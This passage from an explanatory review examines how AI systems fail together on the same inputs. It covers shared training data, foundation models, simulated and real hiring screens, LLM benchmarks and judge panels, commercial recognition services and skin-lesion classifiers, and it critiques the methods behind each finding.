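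A likely reason is that models with a shared sample also share its gaps, whereas separate samples each have their own chance to include someone similar to a given person. Larger samples from the same source resemble one another more, and the two conditions did tend to converge as the samples grew. There were exceptions, including cases where models with separate samples had the higher ratio. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the instability partly to the small number of systemic failures.

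In the census data, the ratio for racial groups stayed close to 1, while the ratio for individuals was consistently higher. An audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of this effect.

### Sharing a foundation model

The second test involved foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch on these photographs alone and adapted others from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a much larger collection of images and text. They adapted CLIP in two ways: *probing*, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top, and *finetuning*, which adjusts all its parameters. For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. They used probing, finetuning and a third method,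 BitFit, which changes only a small set of parameters.

| | Predicted order, most homogeneous first | Observed order |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Probing, finetuning, from scratch | From scratch, probing, finetuning |
| Text | Probing, BitFit, finetuning | Probing, then BitFit and finetuning about equal |

The models that shared no foundation model had the most homogeneous outcomes on the photographs, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's broader training kept the others from doing so.

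If that is right, the experiment had no comparison group without sharing, because every model learned from the same photographs and some also shared CLIP. Adding a shared component can then reduce overlap by correcting a weakness that all the models would otherwise have had. A clearer test would give some models the same foundation model and others different foundation models of similar quality.

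Differences in accuracy probably don't explain the surprising result, because the models trained from scratch were presumably the least accurate, and less accurate systems tend to have lower ratios.

The text results were closer to the prediction, but BitFit, which left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged, produced about as much homogenization as finetuning, which can change all of them. The proportion of shared parameters therefore seems a poor measure of how much two systems share. The four text tasks used unrelated documents, so Bommasani and colleagues could compare only groups defined by the gendered words in each text, not individuals.

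### A simulated labour market

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of sharing models on hiring. They had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 real resumes against 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which every firm advertises the same job, ranks all the applicants and interviews the top quarter. The firms ranked applicants in one of five ways:

- All firms used the same model.
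- Each firm used a random model from the same company.
- Each firm used one of the companies' latest models.
- Each firm used a random model from the full set.
- Each firm ranked applicants at random.

If all the firms use the same model, they interview the same people, so 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere, however many firms there are. If 20 firms rank applicants independently at random, that share falls to 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, it was about 20%. Limiting the choice to one company's models or to the latest models raised exclusion slightly, but by much less than having every firm use the same model.

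The gap between 20% and 0.3% can overstate the harm done by correlated errors, because the random-ranking baseline ignores qualifications. Suppose all the models reject the same 12 unsuitable applicants out of 60 and choose independently at random among the other 48. Each firm then interviews 15 of the 48, and each of the 48 has a 0.06% chance of being passed over by all 20 firms. The exclusion rate is again 20%, even though the models agree only on who is unqualified. The same rate could also arise if all 60 applicants were equally good and the models all rejected the same 12 for an arbitrary reason.

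Kim and colleagues chose the 60 resumes to go with 30 different jobs, so many were probably a poor match for the single job in each market. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason.

Other results from Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that the models also shared mistakes. They rated 450 pairs of resumes and jobs by hand and subtracted these ratings from the models' ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65. But subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings puts any human error into both differences. If human ratings had twice as much random variance as each model's ratings, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.67. A better test would count exclusions only among applicants whom several human raters considered suitable.

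### Effects on applicants and firms

Kim and colleagues also simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hire one person. They used a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to the match they have. Thirty people are hired whichever models the firms use, so this version takes account of Hedden and Raghavan's objection that the number of jobs is fixed.

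Applicants who found a job got the best matches, by their own preferences, when all firms used the same model. Applicants at the top of a shared ranking receive offers from many firms and can pick their favourite. Random ranking gave the worst matches. This measure of welfare leaves out applicants without a job, but their number was the same in every market.

Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. People without the time or money for many applications may therefore do relatively better under a monoculture.

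Among the markets with language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one, because the applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to be hired. Firms did best with the latest models, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Greater accuracy evidently outweighed the loss of diversity. Hedden and Raghavan report a similar trade-off in their simulations, where firms did best when they shared one system that combined many algorithms, slightly worse when each used a different algorithm, and worse still when they all used a single ordinary algorithm.

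Making firms' decisions more varied would therefore have drawbacks. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of cases in which equally accurate models reach different decisions, points out that variety reduces homogenization but makes each individual decision more arbitrary. The random ranking in Kim and colleagues' simulation is the extreme case, in which almost everyone gets an interview somewhere and merit plays no part.

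### From cause to frequency

When researchers assign models to firms or training samples to models, they can attribute a difference in shared failure to that assignment. But because they also choose how much the systems share, they can't learn from the experiment how common such sharing is in practice. Nogueira and colleagues also excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, which makes differences easier to detect, but their results therefore don't estimate how often programs fail together in ordinary use. Knight and Leveson came closer to estimating that rate because they generated inputs to match what Boeing staff considered realistic for the application.

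Independence is also much easier to disprove than to prove. A thousand unexpected joint failures were enough to reject it for the interceptor programs. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

For hiring, the missing information is how many firms use the same model. Suppose 20 firms each interview a quarter of the applicants. Some share one model, and the rest choose applicants independently at random.

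| Firms that share a model | Applicants whom nobody interviews |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 75% |

Increasing the number of firms from 10 to 15 more than quadruples the exclusion rate. Determining where a real labour market falls in this range requires data on which models firms use and how closely they follow the rankings.

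## Tests across many language models

Researchers can also give the same questions to released language models to measure how much the failures of models people use overlap. Because these models' training data and designs were not assigned at random, such tests are better at measuring shared failure than at explaining it.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using answers published on two leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs one, and Stanford runs the other, called Helm. Both use questions from versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues calculated the agreement rate described earlier, which counts only questions that both models got wrong.

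| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agree more often than random choice would | 100% | 97.5% |

Tempting wrong options probably explain some of the gap between the observed and random rates. If one wrong option on each Helm question drew three-quarters of all mistakes, even unrelated models would reach the observed 60%, so the averages alone don't show that models share flaws. Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair answered the same questions.

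Sharing a developer made little difference. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Chen also found only small differences in φ, the error correlation. In a pool of 15 models, the average φ on a mix of easier benchmarks was 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

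Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. A buyer who wanted a backup for one might choose the other because it comes from a different company, but would gain almost nothing from it.

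Agreement on wrong answers also affects tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key, and found that this inflated the scores of weaker models. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of questions and the other model on 70%. Both are right on 68% and both are wrong on 8%, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. The judge then marks 68% + 4.8% = 72.8% of the model's answers as correct, which is 2.8 points too many. A model more accurate than the judge usually gets too low a score, because the judge marks its right answers wrong on questions the judge itself got wrong.

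### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

On Helm, the models' accuracy had a larger effect on how often their errors agreed than their developer did. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74%, and if both are one standard deviation less accurate, it is 52%. The effect was much weaker on Hugging Face, where the corresponding figures are 40%, 45% and 39%.

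Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues, who developed the similarity measure CAPA, also concluded that more capable models make more similar mistakes. CAPA adjusts for accuracy in a different way, so the pattern is probably not an artifact of one formula. But neither measure compares pairs of strong models and pairs of weak models on the same errors. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, so their remaining errors are more likely to involve a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

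Even a few mistakes in the answer key could matter. Suppose any two models give the same answer on 40% of their real joint errors, and the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions that all the models answer correctly. The key then marks every model wrong on those 20, and every pair gives the same answer on all of them.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Real joint errors | 40 | 300 |
| Real joint errors on which the pair agrees | 16 | 120 |
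| Questions with a wrong key, on which the pair agrees | 20 | 20 |
| Measured agreement | 36 of 60 (60%) | 140 of 320 (44%) |

The strong pair appears to make more similar mistakes than the weak pair, although its real mistakes are no more alike. Part of the finding could therefore come from the test, but this doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

Two models can also agree more often when both are wrong, yet give the same wrong answer to fewer questions overall. If two weak models both fail on 25% of questions and agree on 52% of those, they give the same wrong answer to 13% of all questions. If two strong models both fail on 6% and agree on 74% of those, they give the same wrong answer to about 4%.

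*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) offers related evidence from repeated runs of single models. In a graduate course, 53 students collected 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, an average of 82% of a smaller model's answers to a question matched its most common answer, compared with 89% for the full-size model. But the full-size model's most common answer was right slightly less often (48% versus 52%). When at least 80% of the full-size model's answers to a question agreed, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. So one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate, and running the more consistent model again will seldom correct a mistake.

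In an exploratory check, Ding also tested whether the GPT models shared wrong answers with three of Anthropic's Claude models. They did so more often than expected by chance with the two smaller Claude models but not clearly with the largest, which would be surprising if overlap simply rose with capability. There is fairly good evidence that better models agree more often when they are wrong, but none of these studies shows that systemic failures become more common as models improve.

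### A panel of nine judges

Kohli measured the effective number of agents (n_eff) in a panel of nine models acting as judges. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In three of the four datasets, the models judged how two or more sentences relate, for example whether one follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two replies to a prompt. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset.

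| Dataset | n_eff of nine judges | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Of the 1,000 items from MNLI, the main dataset, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51, so S was 5.1%. The independence baseline, calculated from the judges' error rates, was about 0.004%, or 0.04 items. The ceiling was 28.2%.

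Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels or changing the randomness of the output barely changed n_eff. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy to 69.2%. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair (φ = 0.60).

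Kohli concludes that difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explains little of this correlation, though systemic failures were concentrated on the items people disagreed about.

| Human disagreement about the item | Items | All nine judges wrong | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 334 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Middle third | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Highest third | 333 | 36 | 10.8% |

On 22 of the 51 items, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "right" label, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong. Without these 22, 29 systemic failures remain, or about 3% of all items.

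Kohli seems right, however, that the correlation is not just a product of ambiguous items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, n_eff was still only 2.7. RewardBench, which has fixed right answers rather than majority labels, had the lowest n_eff of all.

But his comparison with people suggests that difficulty matters more than he allows. He reports an n_eff of 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels, based on ten labels drawn at random from the 100 for each item. For any one item these draws are essentially independent, so only differences between items can make the simulated people err together. If each panel had ten members, differences in difficulty alone reduced ten votes to the equivalent of four to six independent ones, a φ of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the judges. Items that varied in difficulty for the judges as they do for people would alone produce about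 a fifth of the judges' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

Kohli's measure also misses items that are hard only for language models. A better test would estimate each item's difficulty from models outside the panel, as Kuai and colleagues did for their index.

### How often every model fails

Chen counted systemic failures directly in a pool of up to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several small open models. The next table compares the results with those from Kohli's main dataset and from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models without internet access or other tools.

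| Test | Source | Models | Form of answer | Every model wrong | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | Kohli | 9 | 3 options | 51 of 1,000 | 5.1% |
| Colombian law | *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 4 options | 5 of 305 | 1.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Chen | 67 | Free response | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics | Chen | 67 | Free response | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
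| Competitive programming | Chen | 18 | Program | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Chen | 52 | 4 options | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Chen | 18 | Free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The rows don't form a ranking because they cover different numbers of models. Still, 67 models left about the same share of MATH-500 unsolved as nine judges left of MNLI.

On MATH-500, a Gaussian copula fitted to the models' average tetrachoric correlation predicted an S of 2.1%. The observed S was about 2.5 times as high. A version that gave each pair of models its own correlation predicted 2.3%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates grew with the number of models, from none for random pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Chen attributes this gap to questions that every model gets wrong.

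This is the most direct evidence so far on systemic failure among current language models, but it comes from a single-author preprint and includes few failures. With 17 failures in 330 questions, the 95% interval for S is 3.0% to 8.1%. The programming result is based on only five failures.

### How wrong reference answers inflate S

An error in the answer key can look like a systemic failure. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly gets a 1 in the failure matrix. So does every model that gets the problem wrong, unless its answer happens to match the key. This produces a row of 1s however many models take the test, and Chen's explanation predicts the same row for a question that no model can solve.

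About ten wrong reference answers, or 3% of the questions, would be enough to produce Chen's result. A predicted S of 2.1% means about seven systemic failures in 330 questions, and there were 17. This is only a rough guide, because removing the ten questions would also lower the correlations between models, which would lower the prediction. Chen doesn't report checking the 17 questions by hand.

Grading errors can have the same effect. Chen compared final answers automatically, and an earlier version of the grading program changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. He found the problem and regraded all the stored answers. However, the best model in the pool still scored only 83.6% on MATH-500, which he lists as saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. The remaining errors may be real, but the grader may also be rejecting some correct answers, for instance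 because they are in an unexpected format or the output was cut off.

The programming test is better protected against grading errors. Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grader accepted a solution already known to be correct. All 18 models still failed the same five, about three times as many as the copula predicted (90% interval 1.5 to 6.2). Grading errors therefore probably don't explain the whole surplus, although the interval is wide.

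*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* investigates the likely cause of failure on each of the five questions that all 15 models got wrong.

| Topic of the question | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|
| Authority over consumer protection | The right option was "both" |
| Composition of Congress | The right option was "none" |
| Effect of an agency's failure to reply | The question relied on a document the models didn't have |
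| Who may not sign state contracts | The question was ambiguous |
| When the law begins to protect life | Legal scholars disagree about the answer |

Only the first two are clearly mistakes by the models. If the other three don't count, S falls from 1.6% to 0.7%. These questions had already been through several rounds of expert review, in which 93% of the benchmark's items were edited at least once.

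If the same share of Chen's 17 failures were faulty, about seven would remain, as the copula predicted. Five legal questions are far too few to justify that correction for mathematics. But faulty questions will always be more common among those that every model fails than in the test as a whole. For example, if 1% of questions are faulty and every model fails them, while another 1% are valid but too hard for every model, half of all systemic failures are false. There are usually only a few systemic failures, so checking them by hand takes little time.

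### Multiple choice and free response

The two GPQA-Diamond rows show that the form of a question can greatly change S. Chen removed the four options from the science questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. A panel of five language models graded these against the reference answers by majority vote. S was 12.7%, whereas at least one model had answered each multiple-choice version correctly. Among models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

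Guessing explains much of the difference. If 18 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that they are all wrong is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. For 52 models, it is practically zero. A multiple-choice test with many models can therefore show an S near zero even if no model knows the answers to many of the questions. In practice, nobody could tell which model had guessed correctly.

Mistakes in the answer key would also produce part of this contrast. In a multiple-choice test, a wrong reference answer is one of the options. If each of 52 models has an independent 5% chance of picking it, at least one does so 93% of the time, and the question no longer counts as a systemic failure. A model that writes its own answer is much less likely to match the mistake. Some questions may be impossible to answer as intended without seeing the options.

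The 12.7% figure depends on the grading. It falls to 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough to count an answer as correct, and rises to 24.1% if all five judges must approve. Chen could use only 79 of the 130 questions, because for each of the other 51, at least one model gave no usable answer. Those 51 questions were harder, so the true S may be higher.

Chen concludes that systemic failure depends on whether questions are open-ended, not on their subject. The direction of the effect is convincing, since S was above zero under every grading rule. But systemic failures can also occur in multiple-choice tests, as they did for MNLI and Colombian law. Guessing prevents them only if models spread their guesses over the options, and models often favour the same wrong option.

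### When a vote does worse than its best member

A majority vote of the 15 models on Colombian law was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three others. If the models had failed independently, a vote among 15 with their average accuracy of 75% would have been right about 98% of the time. The shortfall therefore comes mainly from models failing on the same questions, and unequal quality can't explain it.

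The vote did beat the other 11 models and scored almost 10 points higher than the average one. Someone who can't tell which model is best may still be better off with a vote. The researchers could identify the best model only because they had the right answers, and a ranking from one set of questions may not hold for another.

Kohli's panel shows the same pattern. Its vote was less accurate than the best judge on three datasets and matched it on the fourth. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the vote's accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any dataset.

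Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The vote was worse by an average of 10 points on harder questions and 2 points on easier ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, votes among three of them beat votes among three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. So diversity helps, but usually not enough to make up for including much weaker models.

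Choosing one model for each question was no more successful. On the easier questions, the best of the 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and none achieved more than about a tenth of that gain. One was a language model that received a description of each model's strengths and chose the same model for every question.

### Predicting shared errors from how models write

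All these measurements need questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether ordinary writing samples could predict which models will fail together in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected about 50 responses per model to each prompt, and used a file compressor to measure how different each pair of models' texts were.

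A compressor makes a file smaller by exploiting patterns that repeat. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. With C(x) for the compressed size of text x and C(xy) for that of the two texts joined together, the distance is

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 780 bytes together. The distance is (780 − 400) / 500 = 0.76. It would be close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

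This distance also reflects simple features such as how often each character occurs. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou took three further steps.

1. They shuffled the bytes of every response into random order 20 times, which keeps the same characters but destroys all words and phrases, and measured the distances between the shuffled texts.
2. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicts the real distance between two models from the shuffled distance.
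3. They subtracted the prediction from the real distance and averaged the remainder over all the prompts. A positive result means that two models order their text more differently than their choice of characters would suggest.

They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers to those questions. This is a better baseline than random choice because it accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

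Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors, but the relationship was weak. After adjusting for accuracy and for how similar the texts were in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). This accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, so the measure poorly predicts how many errors a particular pair shares. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four.

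The result also depends on the adjustments. Before the correction for shuffled text, greater distance went with slightly more shared error (a correlation of +0.10). Tieman and Markou have a reasonable argument for the correction, but the result would be more convincing if it were repeated on new models with the method fixed in advance. They also didn't test whether choosing models that write differently makes a group more reliable. A company with even a few hundred graded cases would probably learn more by counting joint failures.

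### From single questions to agents with tools

None of these studies tested agents that search for information, use software or work through a task in many steps. Tools could remove some systemic failures. Two of the ten hardest questions about Colombian law relied on a document the models didn't have, and another concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data. An agent that could look up the document or the ruling might have answered correctly. But if every agent used the same search tool and it returned a law no longer in force, they could all fail on questions that some would have answered correctly from memory.

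The models in Chen's programming test also didn't see the results of the hidden tests, whereas a coding agent can usually run its program, notice an error and try again. Chen left out models designed to reason at length before answering. Extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make failures less correlated, since step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation between Kohli's judges.

Long tasks also give agents more chances to fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and two agents each have an independent 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. At any given step, both make a mistake 0.01% of the time. But each agent fails 18% of all tasks, so both fail the same task 3.3% of the time, often for different reasons. A test of single steps could therefore measure S accurately for those steps and still greatly underestimate S for whole tasks.

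The multiple-choice results are probably the least useful guide to agents, which rarely get a list of options that includes the right one. The free-response and programming tests are closer to what agents do, and they also have the highest values of S. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing complete configurations of a model, its instructions, memory and tools, any of which could increase or reduce the differences between agents. Running the same models on the same tasks with and without tools would show whether tools increase or reduce those differences overall.

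## Records of deployed systems

Researchers chose the questions in all of these tests, and nobody's job or health depended on the answers. Records of systems in commercial use better reflect what people experience, but few are open to study. The two largest studies cover recognition services from 2020 to 2022 and a vendor of hiring algorithms from 2018 to 2022. Both periods end before companies widely used large language models for such work, so the studies are mainly useful as history.

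### Three services for each task

Toups and colleagues used HAPI, an audit in which other researchers sent the same inputs to commercial services each year from 2020 to 2022. It covers three services for each of three tasks: identifying emotions in photographs of faces (Google, Microsoft and Face++), recognising spoken commands (Google, Microsoft and IBM), and classifying text as positive or negative (Google, Amazon and Baidu). The eleven datasets contain about 520,000 inputs.

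DIGIT, one of the smallest datasets, has 2,000 recordings of people saying a digit. Microsoft's service got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the services had failed independently, all three would have failed on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7% of the recordings, or about 53. They actually all failed on 12.9%, or about 258. The next table compares DIGIT with five of the other datasets.

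| Dataset | Task | Independence baseline | S | Ceiling (lowest error rate) | S as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW | Faces | 3.6% | 18.1% | 27.2% | 67% |
| FER+ | Faces | 1.6% | 6.6% | 15.6% | 42% |
| DIGIT | Speech | 2.7% | 12.9% | 21.7% | 59% |
| FLUENT | Speech | 0.004% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 53% |
| WAIMAI | Text | 0.3% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 59% |
| IMDB | Text | 1.4% | 4.3% | 13.6% | 32% |

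The last column shows how often the other two services also failed when the most accurate one did. In most of the eleven datasets, this happened about half the time.

A failure by the most accurate service is a worse sign for the user than a failure by the least accurate one. On DIGIT, the probability that all three services fail rises from 12.9% to 59% once Microsoft's has failed, but only to 27% once Google's has. Averaged over the datasets, the increases were 37 and 16 percentage points. A user who tries the best service first and sees it fail has less to gain from switching than the other services' error rates suggest.

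Ambiguous inputs explain some of the overlap. Ten people labelled each photograph in FER+, and the services shared more failures on the photographs that people disagreed about. But the services also failed together more often than the baseline on photographs that all ten people labelled the same way.

These results come from testing real services on standard research datasets rather than on inputs from their users. Connor Toups told Stanford HAI that his team didn't know what data the companies had trained on, where customers used the services or who was affected. An S of 12.9% on DIGIT therefore doesn't mean that 12.9% of people couldn't use any voice service. The services may fail on one recording of a person's voice and succeed on the next.

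### Which failures get corrected

Because the audit ran for three years, Toups and colleagues could also check who benefits when a service improves. For every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next, they compared the errors the service could have corrected with those it did correct. On average, the other two services had also failed on 27% of the errors available for correction, but on only 10% of those corrected.

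Amazon's results on WAIMAI, a set of Chinese food-delivery reviews, illustrate the pattern.

| Results of the other two services | Share of Amazon's errors in 2020 | Share of the errors Amazon had corrected by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34.1% | 64.7% |
| One right, one wrong | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Both wrong | 36.7% | 11.6% |

Amazon's update was about six times as likely to correct an error when Baidu and Google had both been right as when both had been wrong. It lowered Amazon's error rate by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 reviews. It corrected 78 systemic failures but created 78 new ones, on reviews that Baidu and Google already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures did not fall.

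This could happen without Amazon neglecting anyone, because a review that two other services get wrong is more likely to be hard or mislabeled, and an update is less likely to turn a recorded failure on such a review into a success. This explanation also fits the study's finding that services whose accuracy declined added a disproportionate number of new errors on inputs the other services already got wrong.

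A fall in average error doesn't necessarily leave fewer people without a working service, so a company or regulator has to calculate S before and after the update. It should also count fixed failures and new failures separately, since S can stay the same even when different people are left without a working service.

### Dermatologists and image classifiers

Toups and colleagues also compared models with doctors, using 656 photographs of skin lesions. Two models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged whether each lesion was malignant, and biopsies had shown which ones were. The models were ModelDerm, which was publicly available, and DeepDerm, which came from academic research.

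Both pairs failed together more often than the baseline, the doctors more so than the models. Both doctors were right about 356 lesions, both were wrong about 155, and they disagreed about the other 145. Their average error rate was therefore 34.7%. Independent doctors with that average would both be wrong at most 12% of the time, but these two were both wrong 23.6% of the time. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong in about two cases out of three, which limits the value of a second opinion.

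For patients with the darkest skin, the models' S was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline, whereas for those with the lightest skin it was 1.5 points below. The doctors' results showed no significant variation with skin tone, but their outcomes were more homogeneous than the models' in every group. So these results don't show that a patient with dark skin would be less exposed to shared mistakes by seeing two doctors.

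The numbers are small. If the three skin-tone groups were of equal size, 8.2 points would be about 18 photographs and 1.5 points about three. Two models and two doctors also can't represent all models and all doctors. (The researchers left out a third model because it called nearly every lesion benign. Including it made both the overlap and the disparity larger.)

The models' excess of shared failures over the baseline was concentrated on lesions that the doctors also got wrong, where a doctor would have helped least as a backup. On the lesions that both doctors diagnosed correctly, the models' failures overlapped no more than the baseline predicts.

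### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real job applicants instead of test inputs. Its records come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games, and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

The screening works as follows.

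1. An applicant plays 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Twelve of the games are the same for every position.
2. pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another position that it screens within 330 days.
3. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database.
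4. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. In the study's data, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation and a lower score as a rejection.

The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Employers make the final decision, but the researchers count applications without a recommendation as rejected because positions received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review them all.

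Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received only rejections from the models, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and just 522 made exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 21 people. The evidence for an excess comes from a much larger group. More than half a million people made at least two applications, and the observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications.

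The baseline is the Poisson-binomial one that Toups and colleagues used, adapted to applicants who apply to different positions. For someone who applied to positions X, Y and Z, the baseline is the probability that all three would reject if each considered a different, randomly chosen applicant. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten.

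In a few cases, the reason for the overlap is obvious. Forty-two models served positions at more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two such positions got the same score both times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, an article in *Fortune*, suggests that this happens whenever two companies both use pymetrics. In fact, different models can give different scores to the same game results, and very few people applied to two employers that shared a model. (Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment.)

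### Applying more widely

Records of actual applications can't show whether rejected applicants would have done better elsewhere. They may also overstate the overlap in rejections, because people who find a job stop applying. Those who reach their tenth application may therefore include unusually many who were rejected for earlier positions.

Bommasani and colleagues avoided both problems with a simulation. A pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results, so the company could use models to score a random sample of applicants for jobs they had never applied for. The simulation produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models.

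Nobody was rejected by all 495 models, so S for the whole set was zero. The person with the fewest recommendations got 52. Many real applicants, however, had received no recommendation at all.

Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers restricted each person to a more plausible set of models. If Ann applied for a job screened by model A, and someone else applied for jobs screened by A and B, Ann's set also includes B, because people with similar interests or constraints applied for both. Adding models this way raised the average number per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how often all of them rejected that person.

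The systemic rejection rate first fell below 0.1% with 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Since one model may screen for several positions, an applicant might need to submit more than 25 applications to be screened by 25 models. A recommendation only sends the application to a recruiter, who may not offer an interview.

The figure of 25 is an average for the group and doesn't guarantee success for any particular person. If the person with 52 recommendations picked 25 of the 495 models at random, all 25 would reject them about 6% of the time. That person would need to pick about 60 models to get the probability of rejection by all of them below 0.1%.

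### Whether a common vendor caused the overlap

The study shows that the same people were rejected more often than independent decisions would explain. It doesn't show whether the rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job or how accurately the models predicted it. These records therefore allow only the broader definition of failure given earlier, under which any rejection counts.

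The study also doesn't establish that sharing a vendor caused the excess, because differences between applicants can make rejections overlap, just as differences in difficulty make failures overlap. Suppose a fifth of applicants have an 85% chance of rejection at every position and the rest have a 31% chance, so the average is still 41.8%. Suppose also that every employer uses its own method and makes independent mistakes.

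| | Rejected by all 4 positions | Rejected by all 10 positions |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics records | 10% | 4% |
| Independent employers, identical applicants | 3% | 0.02% |
| Independent employers, applicants who differ as described | 11% | 4% |

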